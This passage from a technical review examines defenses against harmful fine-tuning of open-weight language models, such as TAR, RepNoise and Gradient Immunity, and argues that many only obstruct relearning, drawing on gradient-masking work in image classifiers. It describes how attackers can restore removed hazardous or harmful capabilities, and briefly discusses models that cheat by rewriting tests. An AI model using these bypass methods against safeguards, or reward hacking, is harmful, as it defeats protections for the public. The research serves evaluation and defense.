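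TAR resisted attacks far better than any earlier method in the comparison, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by about 10.6 points on average. The size of λ controls this tradeoff. With λ at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, and its average score after attacks rose to 39.9%.

The gains for refusals were smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks on harmful examples, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the original. Before any attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the original (31.4% compared with 14.7%). Its score on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

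Many of the 26 biosecurity attacks were similar. Twenty-four used one of the two learning rates from the simulated runs, and 20 trained on the same collection of biology text. Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance was inconsistent under parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA and under some learning rates that the simulations had not covered. They also revised their results after an outside team noticed that the order of the training data affected them. A software library had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks had used the same data orders as the simulated attacks. After they fixed this, resistance held for 500 steps but varied with the data order at 1,000 steps. Independent researchers found more gaps in other re-tests, which a later section describes.

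Tamirisa and colleagues expected such weaknesses to be easy to patch, and gave an example. An attack that mixed a phase of harmless training with a phase of hazardous training had broken earlier versions of TAR. A model trained without simulating this kind of attack scored 58.7% after 500 steps of it. When they added a 64-step version to the simulations, the score after the 500-step attack fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. So resistance to one simulated attack does carry over to others and can hold against longer ones, but the developer had to think of this kind of attack before simulating it.

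### Why the objective rewards obstruction

L_block measures the model only at points along the simulated runs, including their ends. It can be low because the model no longer holds the knowledge and 64 steps are too few to teach it, or because the model still holds the knowledge but its weights are where those 64 steps don't recover it. Neither L_block nor L_retain penalizes leaving the knowledge in place, and a model that resists for 64 steps but relearns the knowledge after 2,000 scores as well as one that never relearns it.

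A wide enough set of simulated attacks would distinguish removing the behavior from only obstructing relearning, because a model that obstructed only some fine-tuning procedures would fail against the others. Henderson and colleagues' definition of the attacker's gain is broad enough, because it takes the best result over everything the attacker can try. But their algorithm, like TAR, trains against a much smaller set of simulated attacks. Obstruction can survive this training because the set leaves out most of the procedures an attacker could use.

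The best evidence in TAR's own experiments comes from a version trained without the initial safeguard. It scored 47.3% on WMDP-Bio before any attack, so it still held some of the material. After attacks that fine-tuned it on hazardous biology, its average score fell to 35.5%, almost the same as the full method's 35.2%. Judged by its score after fine-tuning, it was about as safe as the full method's model, which could barely answer the questions before the attacks.

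Part of such a drop is general damage to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general knowledge was low too. They accept this because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but warn that harmless users would need to keep hazardous text out of their training data. Fine-tuning on economics texts, which were unrelated to the safeguard, worked normally and raised the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%.

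The way the attacks failed also looks more like blocked learning than missing knowledge. In one 1,000-step run against the TAR biosecurity model, the attacker's text-prediction loss never fell below 7 and stopped improving after about 200 steps. A loss of 7 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in a thousand. A model that lacked only knowledge of hazardous biology would predict the ordinary English in the same text much better, and its loss would keep falling as it trained.

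The argument has a limit, because removing the knowledge would also produce wide generalization. MLAC resisted up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning after simulating 16 in training, and TAR resisted 500 after simulating 64, with several optimizers and on text it had never seen. A block tuned narrowly to the simulated steps would have failed soon after them, so these results show that the block was broad, but they don't show that the knowledge was gone.

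None of these experiments concerned reward hacking. A developer could run the same algorithm with demonstrations of test-rewriting as the attack data, and the resulting model might resist relearning from demonstrations while keeping its tendency to cheat. It is unclear whether it would also resist reinforcement learning, because the simulated attacks described here all used supervised fine-tuning. Simulating reinforcement learning in the inner loop would take more compute, since the model would have to generate and score its own attempts at every step.

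### Successors

Seven of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed include a simulated attack in their training objective. The same objective can favor a model that still refuses or one that has become useless, depending on what the developer measures at the end of the attack. Zloczower and colleagues group MLAC and TAR with the methods that leave the attacker's training no productive direction, and argue that the fifteen defenses hide the path to the harmful behavior without removing it.

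Later work has tried to make the simulation stronger or run it with less compute. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) proposed another form of two-level adversarial training, in which a second, smaller neural network replaces the simulated fine-tuning run. This network takes the model's internal activations on a harmful prompt as input and produces a LoRA patch that pushes the model toward the harmful answer. The developer alternates between training the network to produce more damaging patches and training the model to prefer the safe answer even with the patch applied. To preserve ordinary ability, the developer also applies a separate loss to the model without the patch.

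Because a network generates the patch, the developer can differentiate through the whole attack without a first-order approximation. Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights against 52 attacks. They report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier methods and lost less than 0.5% on tests of general ability. The attacks include jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights, so the 27.4% figure combines resistance to relearning with resistance to jailbreaks. The simulated attacker is also narrower than TAR's in one respect. It adds a single low-rank patch and never trains for hundreds of steps, so the model isn't trained against attackers who do. The training still scores only the patched model, so it can succeed even if the weights keep everything needed to produce harmful answers.

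*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* instead makes the simulated runs longer. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy on harmful answers for 300 steps and records how far each weight moved. It then adds this fixed displacement to the model during the next 1,000 defensive steps and trains the model to give safe answers both with and without it. Reusing the displacement extends the first-order approximation by also holding the displacement fixed as the model changes. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 2.5 for TAR and 1 for ordinary safety training. Simulated attacks of only 50 steps gave little protection, and the gains leveled off beyond 300.

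The main tests attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems, using the same learning rate and batch size as the simulated attacks. When the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, the dataset used in the simulations, the model trained with PATCHER answered 18.2% of the harmful prompts in a standard set, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training and 91.2% after TAR. With harmful examples from a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 37.1% for PATCHER and 70.4% for ordinary safety training. With a third, Toxic-DPO, they were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when only the harmful examples changed.

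## Other ways to make fine-tuning stall or backfire

Defenses can also make fine-tuning fail without simulating an attack. Someone who wants to undo a safeguard has to bring back the unwanted behavior and keep the model useful, and a defense can target either requirement. Zloczower and colleagues write these requirements as L_h ≤ τ_h and L_c ≤ τ_c. The loss L_h is low when the model readily gives harmful answers, the loss L_c is low when it does well on ordinary tasks, and the thresholds τ are the highest losses the attacker would accept.

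Twelve of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues survey target L_h so that training on harmful examples makes little progress, which they call anchoring. The other three use what they call self-destruction, letting L_h fall but making L_c rise with it, so the attacker ends up with a harmful model that is useless for anything else.

### Four training objectives

Every defense in the survey starts from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless ones. The defenses differ in the terms they add to this loss, which Zloczower and colleagues reduce to four templates. In the table, θ stands for the released weights, and λ, β and γ set how much each added term counts.

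| What the developer trains for | Objective to minimize | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety that survives any small change δ | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | sharpness-aware unlearning and five others |
| Activations on harmful text that carry no usable structure | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + γR_purge(θ) | RepNoise and one other |
| A chosen outcome after a simulated attack, which turns θ into θ′ | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | Booster, CTRAP, TAR, MLAC and three others |
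| Harmful progress that damages ordinary ability | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM and one other |

Two defenses each combine two templates, so the table counts them twice. R_purge is high when activations on harmful text still have structure that training could use. R is high when the attacked model has a property the developer wants to prevent. L_couple is high when training can improve harmful answers without hurting harmless ones.

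The simulated attack serves both strategies. Booster, TAR and MLAC use it for anchoring, and CTRAP uses it for self-destruction.

### A flat region around the released weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, trained a model to stay unlearned even after the worst small change to its weights. They minimize

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ), plus λL_r(θ)

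Here L_f is the forget loss, which is low when the model is bad at the material to forget, and L_r is the loss on text to retain. The number ρ limits the length of the change δ. When ρ is small, the loss is nearly linear within that distance, so the worst change is a step of length ρ straight up the gradient. Substituting this step gives

L_f(θ + δ) ≈ L_f(θ) + ρ‖∇L_f(θ)‖

The training therefore penalizes the length of the forget loss's gradient. This is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers developed to help models do better on new data. If the attacker trains on the forget loss with its sign reversed, the attacker's gradient has the same length, so relearning starts where the loss is nearly flat.

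Fan and colleagues added SAM to negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the hazardous text as examples of what not to write. They then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B on a few samples of that text. The table gives the resulting WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent.

| | Before relearning | 20 samples, one epoch | 20 samples, three epochs | 60 samples, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
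| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 |

SAM slowed relearning with little extra loss of general knowledge. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 42% with it and 44% without. It also helped when the fine-tuning data were news articles, math problems or movie reviews. But fine-tuning on sixty samples still brought accuracy on the subject back to 55%. That is too few samples to teach a model the subject from nothing, so the knowledge was still there. Fan and colleagues claim resistance to relearning, and their results support a modest effect.

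Flattening the loss slows relearning, but so does making it steeper, as SpecDef does. Rosati and colleagues doubt that simple flattening can work for long, because low curvature lets an attacker use a larger learning rate. They acknowledge that a more selective reduction in curvature might give some resistance.

The size of ρ is another reason for doubt. Fan and colleagues set it to 0.01 and found that 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. AdamW's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, so a step at 10⁻⁵ on all of Zephyr's seven billion weights can cover a combined distance of about 0.8, roughly eighty times ρ. An attacker can therefore leave the protected region in one step. Any slowdown after that depends on how far the flat region extends beyond the distance used in training.

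Booster, a 2024 method, arrives at almost the same penalty from a simulated attack. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the developer takes one harmful training step of fixed length α,

θ′ = θ − α∇L_h(θ)/‖∇L_h(θ)‖

and penalizes the attacker's gain, L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′). For a small α, the gain is about α‖∇L_h(θ)‖, so Booster also penalizes the length of a gradient. TAR and MLAC, in contrast, measure how harmful the model is after the simulated attack, while Booster measures only how much the step helped.

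Booster aims to weaken the effect of harmful training, which is a form of resistance, but nothing in its objective requires the model to lose what produces the harmful behavior. A small drop in harmful loss after one step does not mean that the behavior is far from the released weights. Suppose the harmful loss is 5 within a distance of 0.2 from those weights and falls to zero just beyond. With a step size α of 0.1, the value Zloczower and colleagues used when they rebuilt the defense, the penalty is zero, although the harmful behavior is just over two such steps away.

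### Pushing activations toward noise

RepNoise is harder to classify because its developers claim removal. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful representations in place and merely routes around them. (Domenic Rosati is also the first author of the SpecDef paper.) A representation is the pattern of activations that a text produces inside the model. They train the model to minimize

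L_harmless − βL_h + γL_noise

L_harmless preserves ordinary ability, and −βL_h makes the model bad at predicting harmful answers. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise, and training reduces this distance layer by layer.

The argument for removal comes from information theory. Later layers receive information about the input only through the activations of earlier ones. If the activations on harmful text were random noise, independent of the text, they would carry no information about it, and later layers couldn't produce an answer that fit the question. Making the model bad at harmful answers without adding noise doesn't achieve this, because the early layers can keep the information while only the last layers stop using it.

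The experiments support part of this account. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat on up to 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs at three learning rates, and an automatic classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers. With 10,000 pairs, the original model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. A model trained without the noise term reached between 0.70 and 0.77, while the RepNoise model reached only 0.12 or 0.13.

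RepNoise gave no protection at all when the first ten layers were frozen during training, so the defense had to change those layers to work. It did protect against five categories of harm left out of its training. After RepNoise, simple classifiers that read the model's activations were worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones than they were on the original model.

However, a control experiment in the RepNoise paper suggests that something other than missing information held back the attack. A model with random starting weights, trained on the same 10,000 harmful examples, scored between 0.82 and 0.86. The paper describes this as a poor control because a model can reach that score just by copying the harmful text. But a model that had lost only its harmful knowledge could copy the text too, and it would start out knowing English. The RepNoise model learned far less from the same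 data than the model with random weights. Its refusals cannot explain this, because the original model had refusals too, and the same training removed them. So RepNoise must have blocked some learning, whatever else it removed.

To turn only harmful text into noise, the model must also recognize it. In a plot of the last layer's activations along their two main directions, the RepNoise model had squeezed the harmful examples together, losing much of what distinguishes one harmful text from another. But one direction still separated them from the harmless examples.

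The limits that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues report also suggest that RepNoise slows relearning without removing the behavior. Fine-tuning can defeat RepNoise with a higher learning rate and more data, or with harmful questions from HEX-PHI, a dataset that the defense training did not use. The HEX-PHI result alone could mean that RepNoise removed only the knowledge that its own training data covered, but that would not explain why a higher learning rate helps fine-tuning defeat it on data it did cover. When Rosati and colleagues later applied RepNoise to hazardous biology, fine-tuning brought the model above 60% on WMDP-Bio after an average of 30 to 40 steps at four of the five learning rates.

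Researchers disagree about how to classify RepNoise. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way to eliminate harmful representations. Zloczower and colleagues count it as anchoring, arguing that noisy activations leave harmful fine-tuning without a useful gradient. They did not test this classification by attacking RepNoise or any other defense built on its template.

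The evidence fits obstruction better than removal, although some removal may have happened too. None of it concerns reward hacking, and Rosati, Wehner and colleagues left attacks that use reinforcement learning to future work.

### Slowing training on one kind of data

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues also require that a protected model remain easy to train on harmless data. RepNoise met this requirement on five tasks that turn structured data into text, where the protected and original models improved about equally. SpecDef is not designed to meet it, because the method raises the curvature for all data alike.

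Conditioning-based immunization tries to slow training only on the unwanted data. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. When it is high, no single learning rate suits every weight, as with the rescaled weight a = 100u. The curvature depends on the data as well as the weights, so the same model can have a low condition number on one dataset and a high one on another.

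Suppose a frozen network turns each input into two independent numbers, its features, and fine-tuning trains only a final layer with one weight per feature. With a squared-error loss, the curvature for each weight is the average square of its feature. Let the features have typical sizes of 1 and 100 on harmless inputs, and of 1 and 1 on unwanted inputs. The developer now changes the network so that it divides the second feature by 100:

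| | Feature sizes | Curvatures | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, before | 1 and 100 | 1 and 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless data, after | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Unwanted data, before | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Unwanted data, after | 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.0001 | 10,000 |

At a learning rate of 1, the harmless task now takes one step. On the unwanted task, the second weight learns as slowly as b did in the earlier example, and its error takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

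After the change, the second feature holds the same information at a hundredth of the size, so an attacker can make training fast again by multiplying it by 100. The attacker could also undo the change by training the whole network instead of only the final layer. The method is designed to slow training, so even when it works as intended, it obstructs relearning without removing the behavior.

The example also shows that the method cannot work if the features vary in the same way on harmless and unwanted data, because the two kinds of data then have equal condition numbers however the developer changes the network's features. This would be a serious problem for using the method against reward hacking. Honest and cheating solutions involve the same programming problems, tests and files, so their features probably overlap heavily.

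### Relearning that ruins the model

CTRAP and SEAM, both from 2025, are self-destruction defenses. Like Booster, CTRAP simulates one harmful training step, but it has a different training objective. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the developer trains the original weights so that, after the harmful step, the model answers harmless prompts with one fixed error token. An attacker who follows the harmful gradient should therefore end up with a useless model.

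SEAM does not simulate a step. It shapes the angle between the gradients of the harmful loss and the benign loss L_b, which measures how badly the model does on harmless tasks. Its coupling term includes the cosine of that angle,

cos(∇L_h, ∇L_b)

and training pushes it toward −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. A small harmful step of learning rate η changes the benign loss by about

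−η‖∇L_h‖‖∇L_b‖ cos(∇L_h, ∇L_b)

so a negative cosine makes the benign loss rise whenever the harmful loss falls. Computing how the cosine itself changes with the weights would require second derivatives, which SEAM estimates without building the Hessian. Another part of the training raises the harmful loss directly.

Neither design requires removing anything from the model before release. Both rely on the attacker minimizing only the harmful loss. Suppose the harmful and benign gradients in SEAM have equal length and a cosine of −0.9. Descending the harmful gradient alone raises the benign loss nearly as fast as it lowers the harmful one. Descending the sum of the two gradients lowers both losses, each a tenth as fast as descending its own gradient would. This route stalls at the first step only if the gradients cancel exactly.

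A relearning test can give misleading results when a defense makes the model useless as it becomes harmful. If the tester counts steps until the first harmful answers, the behavior looks merely suppressed. If only usable models count, the tester never sees the behavior return, and the defense can look like removal. The test therefore has to measure ordinary ability along with the unwanted behavior.

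Even then, the expected collapse may not happen. When Zloczower and colleagues reproduced the standard attack on CTRAP, harmful answers rose by only 2 to 8 percentage points and average scores on ordinary benchmarks went up slightly. Nine in ten of the attacker's examples were harmless, which may have kept the model from collapsing.

If self-destruction were applied to reward hacking, a model would lose coding ability when fine-tuning made it cheat again. This might discourage someone from restoring the behavior, but the tendency to cheat would remain in the model.

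### A gate that blocks the harmful gradient

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, leave the original weights alone and add a fixed component after the last of the model's main layers. Let h be the list of activations for one token, written as a row. The component first computes

y = (hWhᵀ)h

where W is a fixed matrix and hᵀ is h written as a column. Since hWhᵀ is a single number, s, this only rescales h. The developer builds W from directions in which the activations on a set of harmful examples are zero, which makes hW = 0 for those examples. Every term in the gradient of y contains hW or its mirror image hWᵀ, so the gradient vanishes for those examples and fine-tuning on them changes nothing in the earlier layers.

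The rescaling would disrupt the rest of the model, so a second fixed part, the inverse adapter, reverses it. Since y = sh, the adapter can compute yWyᵀ = s³, take the cube root to get s, and recover h = y/s. On 500 harmless samples, the model with only the adapter active had the same most likely next token as the original every time.

But the two parts cannot both work exactly on the same example. If hW is zero, then s and y are also zero, and the adapter cannot recover h. If s is above zero, the adapter restores h, so the two parts together leave h unchanged. By the chain rule, the adapter then enlarges the gradient by as much as the first part shrinks it, so the gradient does not vanish.

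In practice, Huang and colleagues set the gradient to zero whenever the ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is at or below a threshold. The arithmetic above implies that this rule is what blocks fine-tuning. They also needed approximate directions, because exact ones ran out after 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset.

Huang and colleagues report that with the gate, harmful fine-tuning left the rate of harmful answers unchanged for two models on three datasets. Without the gate, the rate rose in all six cases, for example from 1% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset. The result is less surprising than it looks because they set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in their reference set, which covered the examples used in the attack. They also fine-tuned only the last five main layers, all of which come before the gate, so the attack examples sent no gradient to the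 weights being trained. On the hardest dataset, the threshold also blocked 21% of harmless examples for one model and 31% for the other.

Huang and colleagues did not test the gate against adaptive attacks. They assume that the developer can protect it after release, and they exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain it. They suggest merging the inverse adapter into a neighboring layer to make deletion harder, but describe their work on this as preliminary. The gate does not affect the gradients of any weights that come after it. They claim only that it can make harmful fine-tuning harder, not that it removes the behavior. The model keeps all its original weights, so the gate is purely an obstruction.

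Even an intact gate can fail during ordinary training. Huang and colleagues kept the gate's threshold fixed while training one protected model further on data unlike the data used to set it. Their main text describes some of these data as harmful, but their appendix describes them as harmless. At learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵, the gate still blocked every harmful reference example at the end. At 3×10⁻⁴, it stopped blocking after only a few checks and blocked none at the end.

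## Gradient masking in defenses against adversarial examples

About ten years ago, researchers working to protect image classifiers found a problem much like obstruction. Many of their defenses made attacks fail without removing the weakness the attacks exploited. This is called gradient masking, and the methods for detecting it can be adapted to relearning tests.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

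An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, then x′ is an adversarial example when

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

Here D measures how much the two images differ, ε is the largest difference the attacker may use, c(x′) is the classifier's label for the changed image, and c*(x) is the true label. Under one common rule, the attacker may change every pixel by up to about 3% of its range, which leaves the image looking the same to a person.

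To find such an image, the attacker uses a gradient. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss ℓ changes with each pixel. The simplest attack takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x))

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and staying within ε.

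*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. A smoothed version does have gradients, and images that fool it often fool the original.

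Papernot and colleagues developed a general attack that needs only the target model's answers. The attacker labels inputs by querying the target, trains a substitute model on them, and computes gradients on the substitute. Images that fool the substitute often fool the target too. With 800 queries, the attack produced error rates of 96% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 89% on one hosted by Google. It also worked against defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients near the training images. A one-step gradient attack failed when computed on the distilled model but succeeded when computed on a substitute. The distilled model still made the same mistakes, but its gradients were no longer useful for finding them.

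### Three ways to spoil a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights, and none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defense's design. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other one partly. It divided the causes of obfuscated gradients into three kinds.

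A defense shatters gradients when it makes them missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero, but changing it to 0.75 adds another 1. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier unchanged and used a smooth approximation of the encoding only to compute the gradient. The developers' own attack had left the classifier 50% accurate on CIFAR-10. With the same limit on pixel changes, the new attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

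Another defense produced stochastic gradients by randomly resizing and padding each image before classifying it, so each gradient reflected only one random draw. The developers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack covering many more draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimized their attack for the average over random draws and reduced accuracy to zero.

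Gradients can vanish or explode when they are computed back through a very long computation. PixelDefend creates this problem by cleaning each image with a generative model, which takes many network evaluations in a row. Its reported accuracy under attack was 46%, but Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9% by approximating the cleaning step when computing the gradient.

Some defenses against fine-tuning interfere with gradients in similar ways. The gate in *Gradient Immunity* sets the gradient to zero by rule, much as a staircase function does. SpecDef's inflated singular values make the steps explode. Athalye and colleagues removed exploding gradients in one defense with a change of variables, and an attacker can similarly undo SpecDef by splitting the altered layers. Rosati and colleagues considered slowing fine-tuning by making the gradient noisy but rejected the idea, citing the 2018 results.

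### Warning signs, and their counterparts in relearning tests

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviors that suggest masking. In three of them, a weaker attack beats a stronger one, which should not happen if the stronger attack is working properly. In the other two, a larger perturbation budget does not raise the attack's success rate. The right-hand column of the table gives the relearning equivalent of each sign.

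| Sign in attacks on images | Why it is suspicious | Counterpart in a relearning test |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | The iterative attack is probably stuck | Training a small part of the model restores the behavior better than training all of it |
| Attacks without access to the weights beat attacks with access | Access can only help | A weight change computed on an undefended sibling model restores the behavior, but training the defended model does not |
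| Attacks with no limit on ε fall short of 100% | With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole image | Long training on plentiful examples fails, although it teaches the behavior to a model that never had it |
| Random sampling finds examples that gradient attacks miss | Gradients should search better than chance | Small random changes to the weights restore the behavior, but training does not |
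| Raising ε does not raise success | A larger limit includes the smaller one | More steps or a higher learning rate do not bring back more of the behavior |

The original evaluations of the 2018 defenses contained some of these signs. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, described below, kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access but only 67% against images the attacker had made on a different model. For Defense-GAN, the defense that was only partly broken, an attack that could change images without limit fooled the most vulnerable model just 30% of the time.

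Researchers have tried three of the relearning counterparts in some form. The control experiment for RepNoise corresponds to the unlimited attack, because a model with random starting weights learned far more from the same data than the RepNoise model did. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR resisted LoRA inconsistently, which is close to the one-step sign. Full fine-tuning could in principle reach any weights that LoRA reaches, so if a model resists full fine-tuning but not LoRA, full fine-tuning has probably gotten stuck.

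Zloczower and colleagues give the best example of the last sign. They fine-tuned a model protected by Vaccine, a defense that trains a model to withstand small disturbances to its activations. On a small test batch, the harmful loss was 1.96 after one epoch and 1.93 after five. A run of the same length with a different training objective reached 1.74, so the first run's plateau did not mean that the model had nothing more to recover.

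The two remaining counterparts are proposals by analogy, and a negative result from either would prove little. A change computed on a sibling model may fail only because the two models' weights have diverged. Random changes to billions of weights are unlikely to do anything useful.

Testers also need to check that the attack is strong enough, because a weak one can make a model that relearns quickly look resistant. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with TAR, RepNoise and five other methods at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and none averaged 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At 10⁻⁵, all seven passed 60% within 30 to 70 steps on average.

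Developers of image defenses now routinely report checks for the five signs. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives an example of a clean result. Its classifier was 76.3% accurate against a one-step attack and 43.7% accurate against a 20-step attack, so iteration helped the attacker. It was 59.2% accurate against an attack computed on a different model. As the perturbation limit ε rose from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy fell from 43.7% to zero. The paper concludes that the method does not obfuscate gradients. However, its random search sampled only 100 points per image, and Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000. They also warn that their signs may not cover every case of masking.

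### The argument from images to weights

The argument that relearning tests can fail in the same way has four premises:

1. An image attack and a fine-tuning run both search by following a gradient, one through pixel values and the other through weights.
2. A developer can spoil the gradient without removing what the search is meant to find.
3. A failed search therefore has two possible explanations. Either there was nothing to find, or the search broke down.
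4. Repeating the same search cannot separate the two. A search designed with knowledge of the defense sometimes can.

It follows that resistance to one fine-tuning procedure is weak evidence of removal.

The argument depends most on its second premise, which holds for weights as well as pixels. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking to include gradients that are small, noisy or wrongly directed, and also gradients combined with a poorly conditioned Hessian. Rescaling slowed the two-weight model by making its Hessian poorly conditioned, without removing anything from the model.

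Zloczower and colleagues explicitly make the comparison with image defenses, and classify Booster, Vaccine and two others as gradient-obfuscation defenses. The fourth premise matters in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026). The paper's method slows relearning under plain gradient descent, but it worked less well when Stable Diffusion relearned with Adam, and the model's images then closely resembled those of the original generator.

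### Where the comparison breaks down

An attacker can change an image only within a fixed limit, ε. Robustness depends on whether an adversarial example exists within that limit, regardless of how long it takes to find. Athalye and colleagues write that a defense has gained no robustness if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because the weights can move as far as training takes them and the fine-tuner can also change the architecture, as the attack on SpecDef does. Given enough data and steps, almost any large model can learn almost any behavior, so a relearning test can only measure how much data and training that takes.

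The comparison with gradient masking also assumes that the behavior is still in the model. Anyone can check an image attack by feeding the altered image to the classifier and seeing the wrong label, but a behavior that returns in fine-tuning proves little without a comparison with a model that never had it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran this test on a small Llama model, using a score that rises as a model reproduces more of the forgotten answers. After a brief run on a mixture of forgotten and retained material, the score rose from 0.064 to 0.071 for a reference model trained without the forgotten material, and from 0.105 to 0.742 for a model unlearned with Li and colleagues' method, so the unlearned model had clearly kept the material.

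Fast relearning does not strictly prove that a model retained information about a behavior. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* constructs a case in which two measures of retained information, one for the weights and one for the internal activations, are both zero, and the model still recovers in a single gradient step. The construction is mathematical, and trained language models may never resemble it. Reward hacking is a greater problem in practice, because a capable model can learn it quickly even if it has never done it before.

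Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that an adaptive attacker can unlock any harmful capability that a released model still contains. If they are right, a model that withstands every adaptive attack has lost the capability. But testers can try only some attacks, so each failed attack makes it more likely that the capability is gone but doesn't prove it.

### A defense that was not masking

Two of the nine ICLR defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Both use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. In its main form, the developer chooses weights that minimize

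average over images of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the image. Athalye and colleagues could not break the claims made for it, and the classifier stayed 47% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10. Its developers had also run tests for all five warning signs.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that training a classifier against very small pixel changes only masks its gradient, while training against larger ones gives real protection. They trained one classifier against changes of 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and another against changes of 0.3, then attacked both with changes of 0.3. Attacks computed directly on the first classifier succeeded 10% of the time, but attacks through a substitute succeeded 39% of the time, and this gap is the sign of masking. Against the second classifier, both kinds of attack succeeded about 1% of the time.

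Methods such as MLAC and TAR have the same structure as adversarial training, with a simulated fine-tuning run in place of the pixel change. Their resistance could therefore be real, meaning that even a better attack of the same size would fail. Fan and colleagues' method uses a very small ρ, so it looks more like the classifier trained against changes of 0.15. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

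But real resistance means different things in the two fields. A classifier that correctly labels every image within ε of the original has no weakness left in the range its developer promised to cover, whereas a language model that resists every 500-step fine-tuning run may still contain the behavior.

### How adaptive evaluation became standard

Athalye and colleagues recommended testing every new defense against an adaptive attack, which is one designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. They also recommended reporting the result of the most successful attack on each image. The equivalent for relearning is to report the fewest steps that any of the procedures tried needed to restore the behavior while keeping the model's ordinary abilities intact.

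Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such advice into a checklist that includes adaptive attacks, varied attacks, and a check that each attack has converged. They called the items neither necessary nor sufficient, and said a useless defense could pass them all. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), researchers responded by adopting AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with automatic convergence checks, which became a popular benchmark.

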